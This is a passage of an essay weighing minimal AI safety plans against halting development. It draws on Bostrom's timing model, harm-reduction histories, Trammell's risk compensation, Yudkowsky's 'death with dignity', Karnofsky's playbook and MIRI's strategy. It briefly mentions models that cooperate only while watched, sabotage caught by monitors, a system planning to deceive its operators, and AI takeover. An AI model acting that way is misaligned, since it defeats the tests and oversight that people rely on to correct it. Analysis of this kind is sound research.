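A defender of AI development might accept all of this and still say that the benefits justify the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Kokotajlo used for Plan A. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great change everyone now alive will die too.

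In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

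The model compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait. Suppose the risk is 15 percent today and 1 person in 40 dies each year before the launch. Launching now gives an average of 0.85 × 1,400, or 1,190 years of life. If two years of safety work would reduce the risk to 5 percent, about 95 percent of people would live to see the launch, and the average would rise to roughly 1,270 years. If the same improvement took ten years, only 78 percent would live to see the launch, and the average would fall to about 1,040.

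Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and that poorly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Under many assumptions, he favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. If the risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch. His argument therefore gives little support to a company that could make its AI much safer by waiting two years but refuses to because it wants to stay ahead.

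The model also counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

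Consent also weakens the surgery comparison, because a heart patient decides about his own operation, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. A person with terminal cancer may want to hurry, but a healthy teenager would lose much less by waiting. HSE recognizes that if a regulator only weighs benefits against costs, there is no upper limit to the risk it may impose on someone. It therefore combines this method with the principle that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection.

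*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, which is far below Bostrom's 97 percent and still well below 15 percent. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A chief executive who would launch at a 10 percent risk might hold back at 20 percent, then go ahead once a safety plan has halved the risk. If such executives exist, this is a real objection to minimal plans, but most plans assume that the companies would launch either way.

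### Whom the limits bind

HSE usually gives responsibility for controlling a risk to whoever creates it or is in a position to prevent or reduce it. An AI company fits both descriptions. A chemical company could not expect permission for an intolerably dangerous plant on the grounds that a rival might build a worse one, but AI companies often make a similar argument when they say that a less careful competitor would build the technology anyway.

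HSE is also stricter about new developments than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Making an existing development safer can be expensive compared with refusing permission for a new one. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the same reasoning supports a stricter limit for it, although refusing permission would mean giving up much more than new housing if Bostrom is right about the benefits.

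A researcher who publishes a safety plan is in a different position, because she has not created the danger and may have no power to stop it. If she shows a company how to lower the risk from 30 percent to 20, the risk is still far above any reasonable limit. But someone has to work out how to reduce an intolerable risk when HSE tells a company to do so almost regardless of cost.

Critics can find some support in the Canvey Island case. The ministers called the risk just tolerable only after improvements, so safety measures evidently helped keep the installations open. That was reasonable if the improvements made the site safe enough, but it would be much less reasonable for a government to let an AI company proceed because a plan had reduced the risk to 15 percent. The comparison with other industries strongly supports forbidding that, but it gives a researcher little reason to withhold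 her plan. She could include the limit for other hazards next to her own estimate, so that a minister who reads the plan can see how far the remaining risk exceeds that limit.

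## Needle exchanges and low-tar cigarettes: two histories of harm reduction

Governments can forbid a dangerous activity and still fail to stop it. Public health workers faced this problem in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who injected drugs and shared needles. Community groups began handing out sterile syringes, first in Europe and later in the United States. They didn't require anyone to give up drugs, since a person who won't stop injecting this year can still avoid catching HIV. Brookings (2024) describes the philosophy of this approach as meeting people "where they are" and treating them with respect.

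Defenders of minimal safety plans reason about AI companies much as supporters of needle exchanges reason about drug users. But cigarette companies also marketed low-tar cigarettes as a safer way to keep smoking, and a US court later found that they had used this marketing to defraud their customers.

### What needle exchanges achieved

Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) reviewed 33 systematic reviews in *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* and concluded that needle exchanges probably reduce new HIV and hepatitis C infections by 10 to 40 percent and roughly halve equipment sharing. Treatment with a prescribed opioid such as methadone probably reduces infections by 50 to 60 percent, and the two seem to work best together.

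The evidence is better for HIV than for hepatitis C. One review pooled 12 observational studies covering about 12,000 people and found 34 percent less HIV transmission where people used exchanges, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the reduction was 58 percent. A review of six hepatitis C studies was so imprecise that it was compatible with anything from a 95 percent reduction in the odds of infection to a fivefold increase. Another review, of pharmacy-run exchanges, found 74 percent lower odds of having hepatitis C.

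Opponents feared that free needles would encourage drug use. In a review of 31 observational studies with nearly 53,000 participants, people who attended exchanges were slightly less likely to inject drugs, and attendance had no clear link to how often they injected. Exchanges may also bring people closer to quitting. *Implementation of Harm Reduction Syringe Services Programs* reports that new users of these programs are five times more likely to enter drug treatment. Some of that difference may be because people willing to visit an exchange are also more ready for treatment. One review of 16 studies found no significant effect on treatment, injecting or infections.

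Tonin and colleagues rated most of the reviews as low or critically low in quality. Still, most of the evidence on HIV is consistent, and little evidence suggests that exchanges make people inject more.

### Does an antidote encourage overdoses?

Many exchanges also hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose by restoring the person's breathing. Critics worry about risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Someone with the antidote at home might take a larger dose. The effect on deaths depends on two quantities:

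overdose deaths = number of overdoses × chance that an overdose kills

If naloxone halved the chance that an overdose kills, overdoses would have to double to cancel the benefit.

The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this by comparing American states that expanded access to naloxone at different times. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts afterwards, and no overall drop in opioid deaths. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham 2022) studied counties where needle exchanges had recently opened. HIV rates fell by up to 18.2 percent, but opioid deaths rose, especially in rural counties and in places that opened an exchange after fentanyl had arrived. *The Economist*, in a passage quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space, put the average increase in deaths at 22 percent. In a county with many overdoses and little HIV, an increase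 of that size could easily outweigh the infections prevented.

In an *FAQ* about the paper, Packham says that exchanges achieve their intended goal, and that her results differ from earlier ones partly because most studies examined the AIDS crisis of the 1990s. McKenna, in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, disputes both the timing of fentanyl's arrival and the idea that exchanges led people to take more risks. Timing matters because a county may open an exchange when its drug problem is already getting worse, which makes it hard to isolate the exchange's effect. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs May Help Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* cites evidence that links exchanges to fewer hospital admissions for overdose, because they distribute naloxone.

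Other studies of naloxone support its defenders. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* reports that naloxone access laws reduced overdose deaths by 9 to 14 percent in population studies. According to *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, researchers found no clear evidence of risk compensation among heroin users, probably because naloxone brings on withdrawal, which users dread. The ten emergency patients interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* tended to be more careful when naloxone was available, for the same reason.

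Ten interviews are weak evidence, and studies of whole states and counties have reached conflicting results. But the antidote is so unpleasant that few people would risk an overdose just because they had it, so it seems unlikely to increase risk-taking much. A safety measure that places no burden on its user lacks this deterrent.

### How light cigarettes kept people smoking

Cigarette companies introduced modern filters in the 1950s, as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer became harder to dismiss. Filters lowered the tar and nicotine that a smoking machine collected. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that this seemed at first to be a real improvement. In 1966 a US Public Health Service review concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, and government and industry scientists then looked for ways to lower both.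 Manufacturers hinted in advertisements that the new cigarettes were safer.

They lowered the readings further by making tiny holes around the filter, so that each puff drew in air along with the smoke. The share of cigarettes with such holes rose from about 7 percent at the end of the 1960s to at least 94 percent by 1982, according to CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes*.

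The machines puffed in a fixed way, but smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine. To get it, they took more puffs, inhaled more deeply, held the smoke in longer and smoked more cigarettes. Many also covered the holes with their fingers or lips. *Protecting public health and the environment* describes tests that measured traces of carbon monoxide and cyanide in smokers' bodies. For a given number of cigarettes, these traces were unrelated to the machine's readings for the two poisons.

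The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009) summarizes evidence that cigarette companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to bring health benefits. For some time, the companies understood better than regulators how smokers compensated. They still promoted these cigarettes as "health reassurance" brands to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

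In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had taken part in a scheme to defraud smokers, which included lying about addiction and disease as well as about light cigarettes. She found that they had distorted the truth about light cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting, according to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. She also wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *"Light" and "Low-Tar" Cigarettes*, that the deception calmed smokers' fears and sustained the companies' revenues.

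In 1953 the heads of five companies agreed that none would claim its cigarettes were less risky than the others', which gave the companies less reason to develop safer ones. But she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for a less hazardous cigarette.

Kessler barred the companies from using words such as "light" and "mild" and ordered them to publish corrections. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018. That was roughly half a century after the companies learned that the product didn't work as advertised.

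Researchers still disagree about how much the design affected disease. In *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, Song and colleagues reviewed scientific papers and internal company documents and linked the holes to an increase in one type of lung cancer. The holes make the smoke more toxic by changing how the tobacco burns, and they make it easier to inhale a lot of it. If this is right, light cigarettes did more harm than the ones they replaced.

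*Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, whose lead author has advised tobacco companies, found that people who had only ever smoked filtered cigarettes had a 31 percent lower risk of lung cancer than people who had only smoked plain ones. For the type of cancer that Song and colleagues studied, the reduction was not statistically significant. The US National Cancer Institute had already objected in 2001 that many such studies compare people who smoke the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to filters leads someone to smoke 25 a day instead of 20, that comparison leaves out the harm from the extra five.

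Filters may have spared some smokers from cancer, because comparing filtered with plain cigarettes does not isolate the effect of the ventilation holes. There is much less reason to think the later, ventilated cigarettes helped anyone.

### Five features that separate the two

The two histories differ in who designed the measure, who profited from it, how people measured its benefit, whether users offset that benefit by changing their behavior, and whether the measure kept them from quitting. The same questions apply to a minimal safety plan written by someone outside the AI companies.

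| Feature | Needle exchanges | Light cigarettes | Independent safety plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | community groups and health workers | cigarette companies | outside researchers |
| Who profits | nobody much | cigarette companies | possibly AI companies |
| Measure of benefit | infections among users | smoke collected by a machine | tests of separate safeguards |
| Compensation | little sign of more injecting; dispute over overdoses | enough to cancel most or all of the benefit | unknown |
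| Effect on quitting | probably helps people into treatment | kept smokers from quitting | disputed |

Independent authors do best on the first feature. Marius Hobbhahn and Buck Shlegeris don't sell AI models, and both said their plans were inadequate. An equally frank cigarette advertisement would have told smokers that the new brand would probably kill them too. A company that writes its own safety policy is more like a cigarette maker, because it both designs the measure and sells the product.

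But critics are right that an author, however independent and well-meaning, cannot control who profits from a plan. The Public Health Service did not sell cigarettes, and its reviewers were presumably sincere, yet their 1966 conclusion made low-tar brands look scientifically respectable. An AI company could likewise adopt an outsider's safeguards and advertise the fact without mentioning that the outsider expects a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

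The objectors also have the stronger case on measurement. Health workers could count infections, so researchers could find out when exchanges disappointed in some places. AI researchers can count how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, but they cannot count takeovers prevented. Their test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. A model might cooperate only while watched, like the daughters in Shlegeris's King Lear problem. Testing it would be like testing a cigarette that gives a low reading on the machine and a full dose to the smoker.

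The tests still have some value. People trusted the smoking machine's results for so long partly because the companies that knew its flaws had a reason to hide them. Outside researchers can build a reputation by finding flaws in an AI safety test, so they are more likely to publish what they find.

### When safety work buys more danger

An AI company could respond to better safeguards by building more powerful models. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, mentions training in which people rate a model's answers. This training makes models more reliable, so it may make companies comfortable releasing more capable and more dangerous ones.

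Trammell shows how far this could go with a simple model of a single company. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and the company then decides how much capability, C, to build. The chance of survival is:

P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work raises it if capability stays the same. The people at the company value a catastrophe at zero, life without advanced AI at k, and life with it at k + C. They choose C to get the highest expected value:

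(k + C) × e^(−C/S)

The company's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. So if k is 10 and outsiders do 20 units of safety work, the company builds 10 units of capability and the chance of survival is e^(−10/20), or 61 percent. The table continues the example. In its last column, the company gains nothing from capability beyond 10 units, so it builds no more than that.

| Safety work by outsiders | Survival if more capability is always worth having | Survival if the benefits stop at 10 units |
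|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 61% | 61% |
| 40 | 47% | 78% |
| 100 | 41% | 90% |

At first, safety work makes things worse in both columns, because the company then builds a technology it would otherwise have left alone. Something similar happened with airplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once people were flying anyway, further safety work made each flight much safer, which matches the improvement in the last column.

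Trammell does not know how large the effect is for AI, and his model leaves out competitors. Most minimal plans assume a company that is already racing as fast as it can. Such a company has little room to speed up when its safeguards improve, so most of the safety benefit should remain. A more careful company, which holds a model back until it seems safe enough, has much more room to compensate by releasing models sooner. Safety work may therefore do the most good at reckless companies, which are also the least likely to use it.

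People can also compensate for a benefit that doesn't exist. A comment on Trammell's post points out that a project can do harm overall if people greatly overestimate how much it has reduced the risk. This is roughly what happened with light cigarettes. The comment suggests telling people how far their estimate is from the actual reduction. The possibility of such harm gives independent authors a practical reason to state the remaining risk prominently, as Shlegeris did in his preface.

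### Smokers who would have quit

The effect of a safer cigarette depends on what its buyers would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking kills 50 percent of people who stay with regular cigarettes, 45 percent of those who switch to a light brand and 20 percent of those who quit. Switching prevents 5 deaths among every 100 people who were never going to quit, but causes 25 extra deaths among every 100 who would have quit. If more than one in six of the people who switch would otherwise have quit, the light brand causes more deaths than it prevents, even though it is safer than regular cigarettes.

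Light cigarettes appealed especially to people considering quitting, and tobacco companies marketed them to those people. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* says marketers positioned them as an alternative to quitting. Needle exchanges mostly serve people who have no immediate plans to stop using drugs, and staff can refer them to treatment when they decide to stop.

For AI, quitting would mean halting development. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* says that people worried about AI usually dismissed slowing it down without much thought. That supports the critics, although the essay does not show that safety plans caused the neglect. A plan can also include something like a referral to treatment, as AI 2040's roadmap does by calling for the leading company to develop ways of verifying international agreements. Hobbhahn's plan, which leaves out governments, contains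 much less of this.

Quitting is also a joint decision for AI companies, unlike giving up heroin, because a company that stops alone may fall behind. Its refusal to do so is therefore weak evidence about whether all of them would accept a halt that governments enforced. Even if no company will stop by itself, it doesn't follow that harm reduction is the only option left.

### People who never chose the risk

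Drug users endanger other people, including their sexual partners, but they bear most of the danger themselves. Respect for their choices is part of the case for making their drug use safer without requiring them to quit. An AI company would impose its risk on billions of people who have not consented to it, so it has no similar claim to tolerance, and governments have a much stronger reason to make it stop than to make drug users stop.

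If nobody makes it stop, the bystanders still need protection, and they have done nothing to forfeit it. Road safety may be a better comparison. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and he found some evidence that this shifted deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. Later studies have mostly found that measures such as seat belts save lives overall. But his concern applies more strongly to AI, because a company that responds to better safeguards by taking more risks exposes everybody else to those risks.

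Smokers could still quit after researchers understood the effects of light cigarettes, and the European Union banned the misleading labels in 2003. An AI takeover might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Researchers can learn from smaller failures in existing models, but they cannot run a trial of a takeover.

The lack of a trial matters most if a hesitant company goes ahead because it trusts the safeguard. A plan's author may not know whether such a company will read the plan.

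## Death with dignity: what pessimists propose when failure looks nearly certain

A needle exchange can do a lot of good because most of its visitors will live long enough to benefit. Pessimists think humanity's prospects are far worse. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone, doubling the chance of survival may still leave it close to zero, and it is hard to see why anyone should bother with a safety measure that did so.

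Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried to answer what to do when failure looks nearly certain in a post on 1 April 2022, whose title announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was a joke, as was a closing exchange that let frightened readers believe the whole post was one, but he was mostly serious in between. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recalled hearing him say nearly all of it on days other than April Fools' Day. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the reporter's chance of death by AI at 99.5 percent.

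People who think failure is nearly certain struggle to stay motivated. *MIRI's Death With Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three options for them: change their psychology, persuade themselves that survival is likely after all, or change their goal. Yudkowsky recommended changing the goal from making humanity survive to raising the log odds of survival, which he called dignity.

### Counting in doublings

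The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If p is the chance of survival:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Every doubling of the odds adds one to this number, and Yudkowsky awards one point of dignity for it.

| Odds of survival before and after | Chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
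| 1:1000 to 2:1000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1:100 to 2:100 | 1% to 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 1:10 to 2:10 | 9% to 17% | 8 | 1 |
| 1:1 to 2:1 | 50% to 67% | 17 | 1 |
| 10:1 to 20:1 | 91% to 95% | 4 | 1 |

Raising the odds of survival from 1:1000 to 2:1000 therefore earns as much dignity as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, though the first adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17.

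The scale makes more sense when many people contribute. Ten doublings turn odds of 1:1000 into roughly even odds. The first five raise the chance of survival to only about 3 percent, while the tenth alone adds 17 percentage points. Projects that look useless one at a time could therefore matter a great deal together. Yudkowsky saw this but told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected more bad surprises than good ones.

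Yudkowsky gave an example of dignity in practice. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models might warn a company that its system could be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would probably carry on anyway, since the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without one.

### No clever schemes

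Yudkowsky spent much of the post arguing against the idea that desperation entitles people to try anything. He first rejected the argument that someone with a long-shot plan should act as if it will work because otherwise everyone is dead. People who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. If someone makes three, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the world they are planning for has less than a 1 percent chance of existing. He also thought that such schemes usually do harm, and that they take resources away from people preparing for the world as it is.

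He ruled out lying to keep the public calm or to raise money, because if good people lie, nobody can rely on their word to coordinate when a real opportunity appears. Similarly, he argued that judging a bank robbery meant to help the poor only by the money delivered leaves out most of the consequences, including what happens to a society in which people do this. He also saw no reason to abandon his ethics for a scheme that would fail anyway.

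This advice does not rule out drastic government action. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban backed by military force. One supporter reminded the article's readers that such a treaty does not give anyone permission to pursue reckless schemes of their own, and referred them to the dignity post.

Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind works out which cards could still win the game, then plays as though they will draw one of them. For AI, this means choosing actions that would help in the scenarios where survival is still possible.

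Card players know what is in their deck, but several commenters worried that people working on AI would mistake the few outs they could think of for the only ones. Someone who believed that delaying AI by any means was the last hope might do something terrible and ruin better chances that others were working on. Ladish replied that too few people were trying to make good plans, and mentioned an alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky's constant criticism. He admitted that he did not know of any outs, but he was working on things that an out might require.

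Readers of the original post were just as divided. One of the most popular replies rejected the attitude with an obscenity. Another reader wrote that seeing how little anyone knew had finally convinced them to work on alignment. These replies are slight evidence about the normalization claim, since the same grim message discouraged one person and recruited another.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky replied in an essay on "success without dignity". He thought humanity had more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

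He described how this might happen. The first AIs with roughly human abilities might be fairly easy to align. Developers could train some AIs to argue that others are dangerous, reward the arguments that hold up, and search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves. If this worked, well-behaved AIs would soon greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and could help with alignment research, computer security and detecting dangerous projects. They might also demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to make governments act.

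Karnofsky discussed three common objections: AI might far exceed human ability before anyone has safe human-level AI to help; such abilities might be hard to get without ambitious goals that conflict with ours; and a few misaligned AIs might defeat many aligned ones because attack is easier than defense. He found each plausible but less than 50 percent likely. Even if each had an independent 50 percent chance of being right, there would be a 12.5 percent chance that all three were wrong.

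He expected success to look like a mess up close, as he thought most successful human projects do, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. A bed net with holes in it may still keep somebody from catching malaria. So he offered what he called a playbook, a set of measures that each improve the odds without adding up to a complete plan:

- alignment research
- safety standards, with monitoring to enforce them
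- AI companies that are both successful and careful
- better protection against the theft of models

In his view, even a vague standard that companies could game might help, because it would make releasing a dangerous model more embarrassing and expensive. But a standard that covers only some developers may not help for long. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, pointed out to him that if developers' effective computing power grows fourfold each year, a company outside the rules with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could reach the same danger level two years later. Shulman still thought the extra months could be worthwhile.

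Karnofsky considered support for careful AI companies the riskiest item on the list, since a company can always say it must move fast today to do good later. He also disclosed that his wife co-founded Anthropic, is its president, and owns significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. That gives readers a reason to be careful with this part of his advice, though it has little bearing on whether human-level AI will be easy to align.

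### The beliefs that divide them

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both want to improve the odds of survival, and they mostly disagree about what those odds are to begin with. Suppose a safety measure multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the odds start at 1:1000, the measure adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of survival, or about 4 million expected survivors in a world of 8 billion people. If they start at 1:4, it adds more than 7 points, or about 580 million expected survivors.

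Their starting points depend on beliefs about AI and about people:

| Question | Answer that makes failure look nearly certain | Karnofsky's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will developers have safe human-level AI before far stronger AI arrives? | No | Quite possibly, if only for some months |
| Can AI be that capable without ambitious goals of its own? | Hardly | Quite possibly |
| Can many aligned AIs hold off a few misaligned ones? | No | Probably |
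| Can careless organizations still succeed? | No, even if the technical problem is fairly easy | Yes, with some luck |

The first question matters so much because pessimists don't expect a second try. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. Karnofsky, by contrast, imagined researchers learning from AIs that are useful but not yet strong enough to take over.

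The pessimists' concern about careless organizations may be the least familiar part of their case. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to understand MIRI, reports that its leaders have occasionally suggested that alignment might be fairly easy and that people would still have a very good chance of bungling it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has also denied that he is pessimistic because he thinks the technical problem is extraordinarily difficult.

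An employee of MIRI compared the dispute to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which anybody can predict will win even without being able to predict its moves. A critic answered that MIRI is predicting something much narrower than an AI victory, since the AI might win and then strike a deal with humanity, or might have no goals of its own and remain a tool. The critic thought that ruling out these possibilities required detailed knowledge of how actual AI systems work. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the argument as unfinished.

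Since informed people disagree this much, an outsider probably shouldn't be certain that either side is right, which makes it important to apply Yudkowsky's rule carefully. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the odds of survival are 1:1000 but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are even. She can choose a project that doubles the odds in the grim case or one that multiplies them by 1.4 in the hopeful case. If she averages the dignity earned across both cases, weighted by probability, the first project gets 0.9 points and the second about 0.05. But the first raises her overall estimate of humanity's chances by 0.09 percentage points, and the second raises it by more than 0.8.

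The second project raises the chance of survival by about nine times as much, although she thinks it will probably make no difference. She can avoid the mistake by applying the rule to her overall estimate, which is about 5 percent. The rule then ranks projects in the same order as ordinary probability does. She also isn't pretending to live in the hopeful world, which Yudkowsky warned against, because she gives that world only the probability she thinks it has. A pessimist with even modest doubts therefore has a reason to support some of Karnofsky's measures.

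### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It later spent years on the theory of how rational agents reason, and from 2017 it put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy research program.

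In December 2020 Soares wrote that this program had largely failed. One employee has since said that an ambitious research push around that time was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. By late 2021 Yudkowsky saw no way out through hard work alone, and he published the dignity post a few months later.

In that post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. But after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than the institute had expected. His article was TIME's most-read page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 US Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of an AI doomsday.

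That year the institute made policy and public communication its main work and kept a smaller research program. MIRI (2024) explained in a newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. Its leaders were playing to an out, though one in which they had previously seen little hope. They thought the new strategy was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to.

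Some people close to the institute objected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought its greatest strength was still research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which seemed too few to show that the problem was hopeless. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity arrived quite suddenly.

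In the discussion of the new strategy, another commenter feared that MIRI would lose all credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress. Someone from MIRI replied that real, major progress would be a reason to be less confident in a shutdown, and that the institute should acknowledge it openly.

The campaign has grown since then. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the kind of treaty the institute wants. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports a segment on Fox News and an appearance at a summit for chief executives. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away a thousand copies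 (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

Yudkowsky's forecast about public opinion proved too gloomy within a year. This is a reason to doubt other confident predictions about politics, including the prediction that the race will continue whatever anyone does. Much of the defense of minimal plans relies on that prediction. But more public attention has not yet produced a halt, and the pessimists may still be right about the outcome.

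### Why reject a minimal plan, then?

Yudkowsky's rule looks a lot like harm reduction, because any improvement in the odds earns credit, even if the race has not stopped. In the post he gave some credit to an alignment scheme with a 0.1 percent chance of success, and complained that humanity had no written plan. MIRI has acted in line with the rule. According to its 2024 strategy update, it helped set up shared offices for other AI risk groups, including Shlegeris's Redwood Research, and often encouraged researchers to apply there.

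So pessimists can welcome the research in a minimal plan. They object mainly to relying on it, partly because even a slightly lower chance of a halt can outweigh the plan's benefit. If the odds of survival are 1:1000 in a continuing race and 1:1 after a halt, a plan that doubles the odds in the race does net harm if publishing it lowers the chance of a halt by just 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts the odds in the race at 1:4 would see the same doubling raise the chance of survival by 13 percentage points, and so has much less reason to worry about a small drop in the chance of a halt.

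Pessimists also warn against comfortable assumptions. Hobbhahn's plan assumes trustworthy leaders, no war and no sabotage, and a pessimist would say that he is planning for a world that is easier to save than the real one. This is a bit unfair to Hobbhahn, who listed his assumptions and called the plan inadequate. The criticism applies better to a company that relies on such a plan without stating its assumptions.

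Pessimists also think the risk remaining under most minimal plans is much higher than the plans estimate. To someone who puts it above 90 percent, a 15 percent estimate offers false comfort, even if it is sincere. But this is a disagreement about the facts, and it gives people who find the 15 percent estimate credible no reason to stop planning.

If governments won't agree to a moratorium, MIRI's fallback is for them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide to. This is very close to a minimal plan for governments. Unlike a company's safety plan, it makes a halt easier, so even a critic who accepts the lost-halt claim could support it.

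### The doomed climber

A more radical argument holds that safety work only makes an eventual failure worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height where the fall kills her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

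They apply the same reasoning to AI, where they count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will happen.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, AI can be expected to be more powerful when it first fails.
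4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide safety measures of this kind. The argument doesn't apply to many ordinary precautions. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues examine three replies. The first, which they call Optimism, denies that failure is certain. They answer that making failures rarer isn't enough, because AI would have longer to grow powerful before a failure occurs. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and improving them gets harder as they approach perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and later lapses would be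 worse.

The second reply, mitigation, is that even though AI will fail, a more powerful system need not do more harm, because people can prepare something like a safety net. The philosophers think the same obstacles apply, and add that no net can bring back the dead. But they concede that fixing handles to the cliff might be a great idea, because the handles would help the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall. Some containment measures in minimal plans are meant to work like those handles, by making failures rarer and also limiting what a misaligned model can do.

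The third reply, Holism, considers everything that happens rather than only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village, then a town, then a city, and police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, since that attack now hits the town, but the police should clearly still save it. Cappelen and colleagues treat Holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. The example works better as a challenge to the second premise, because the first disaster is larger but the world is not worse as a result.

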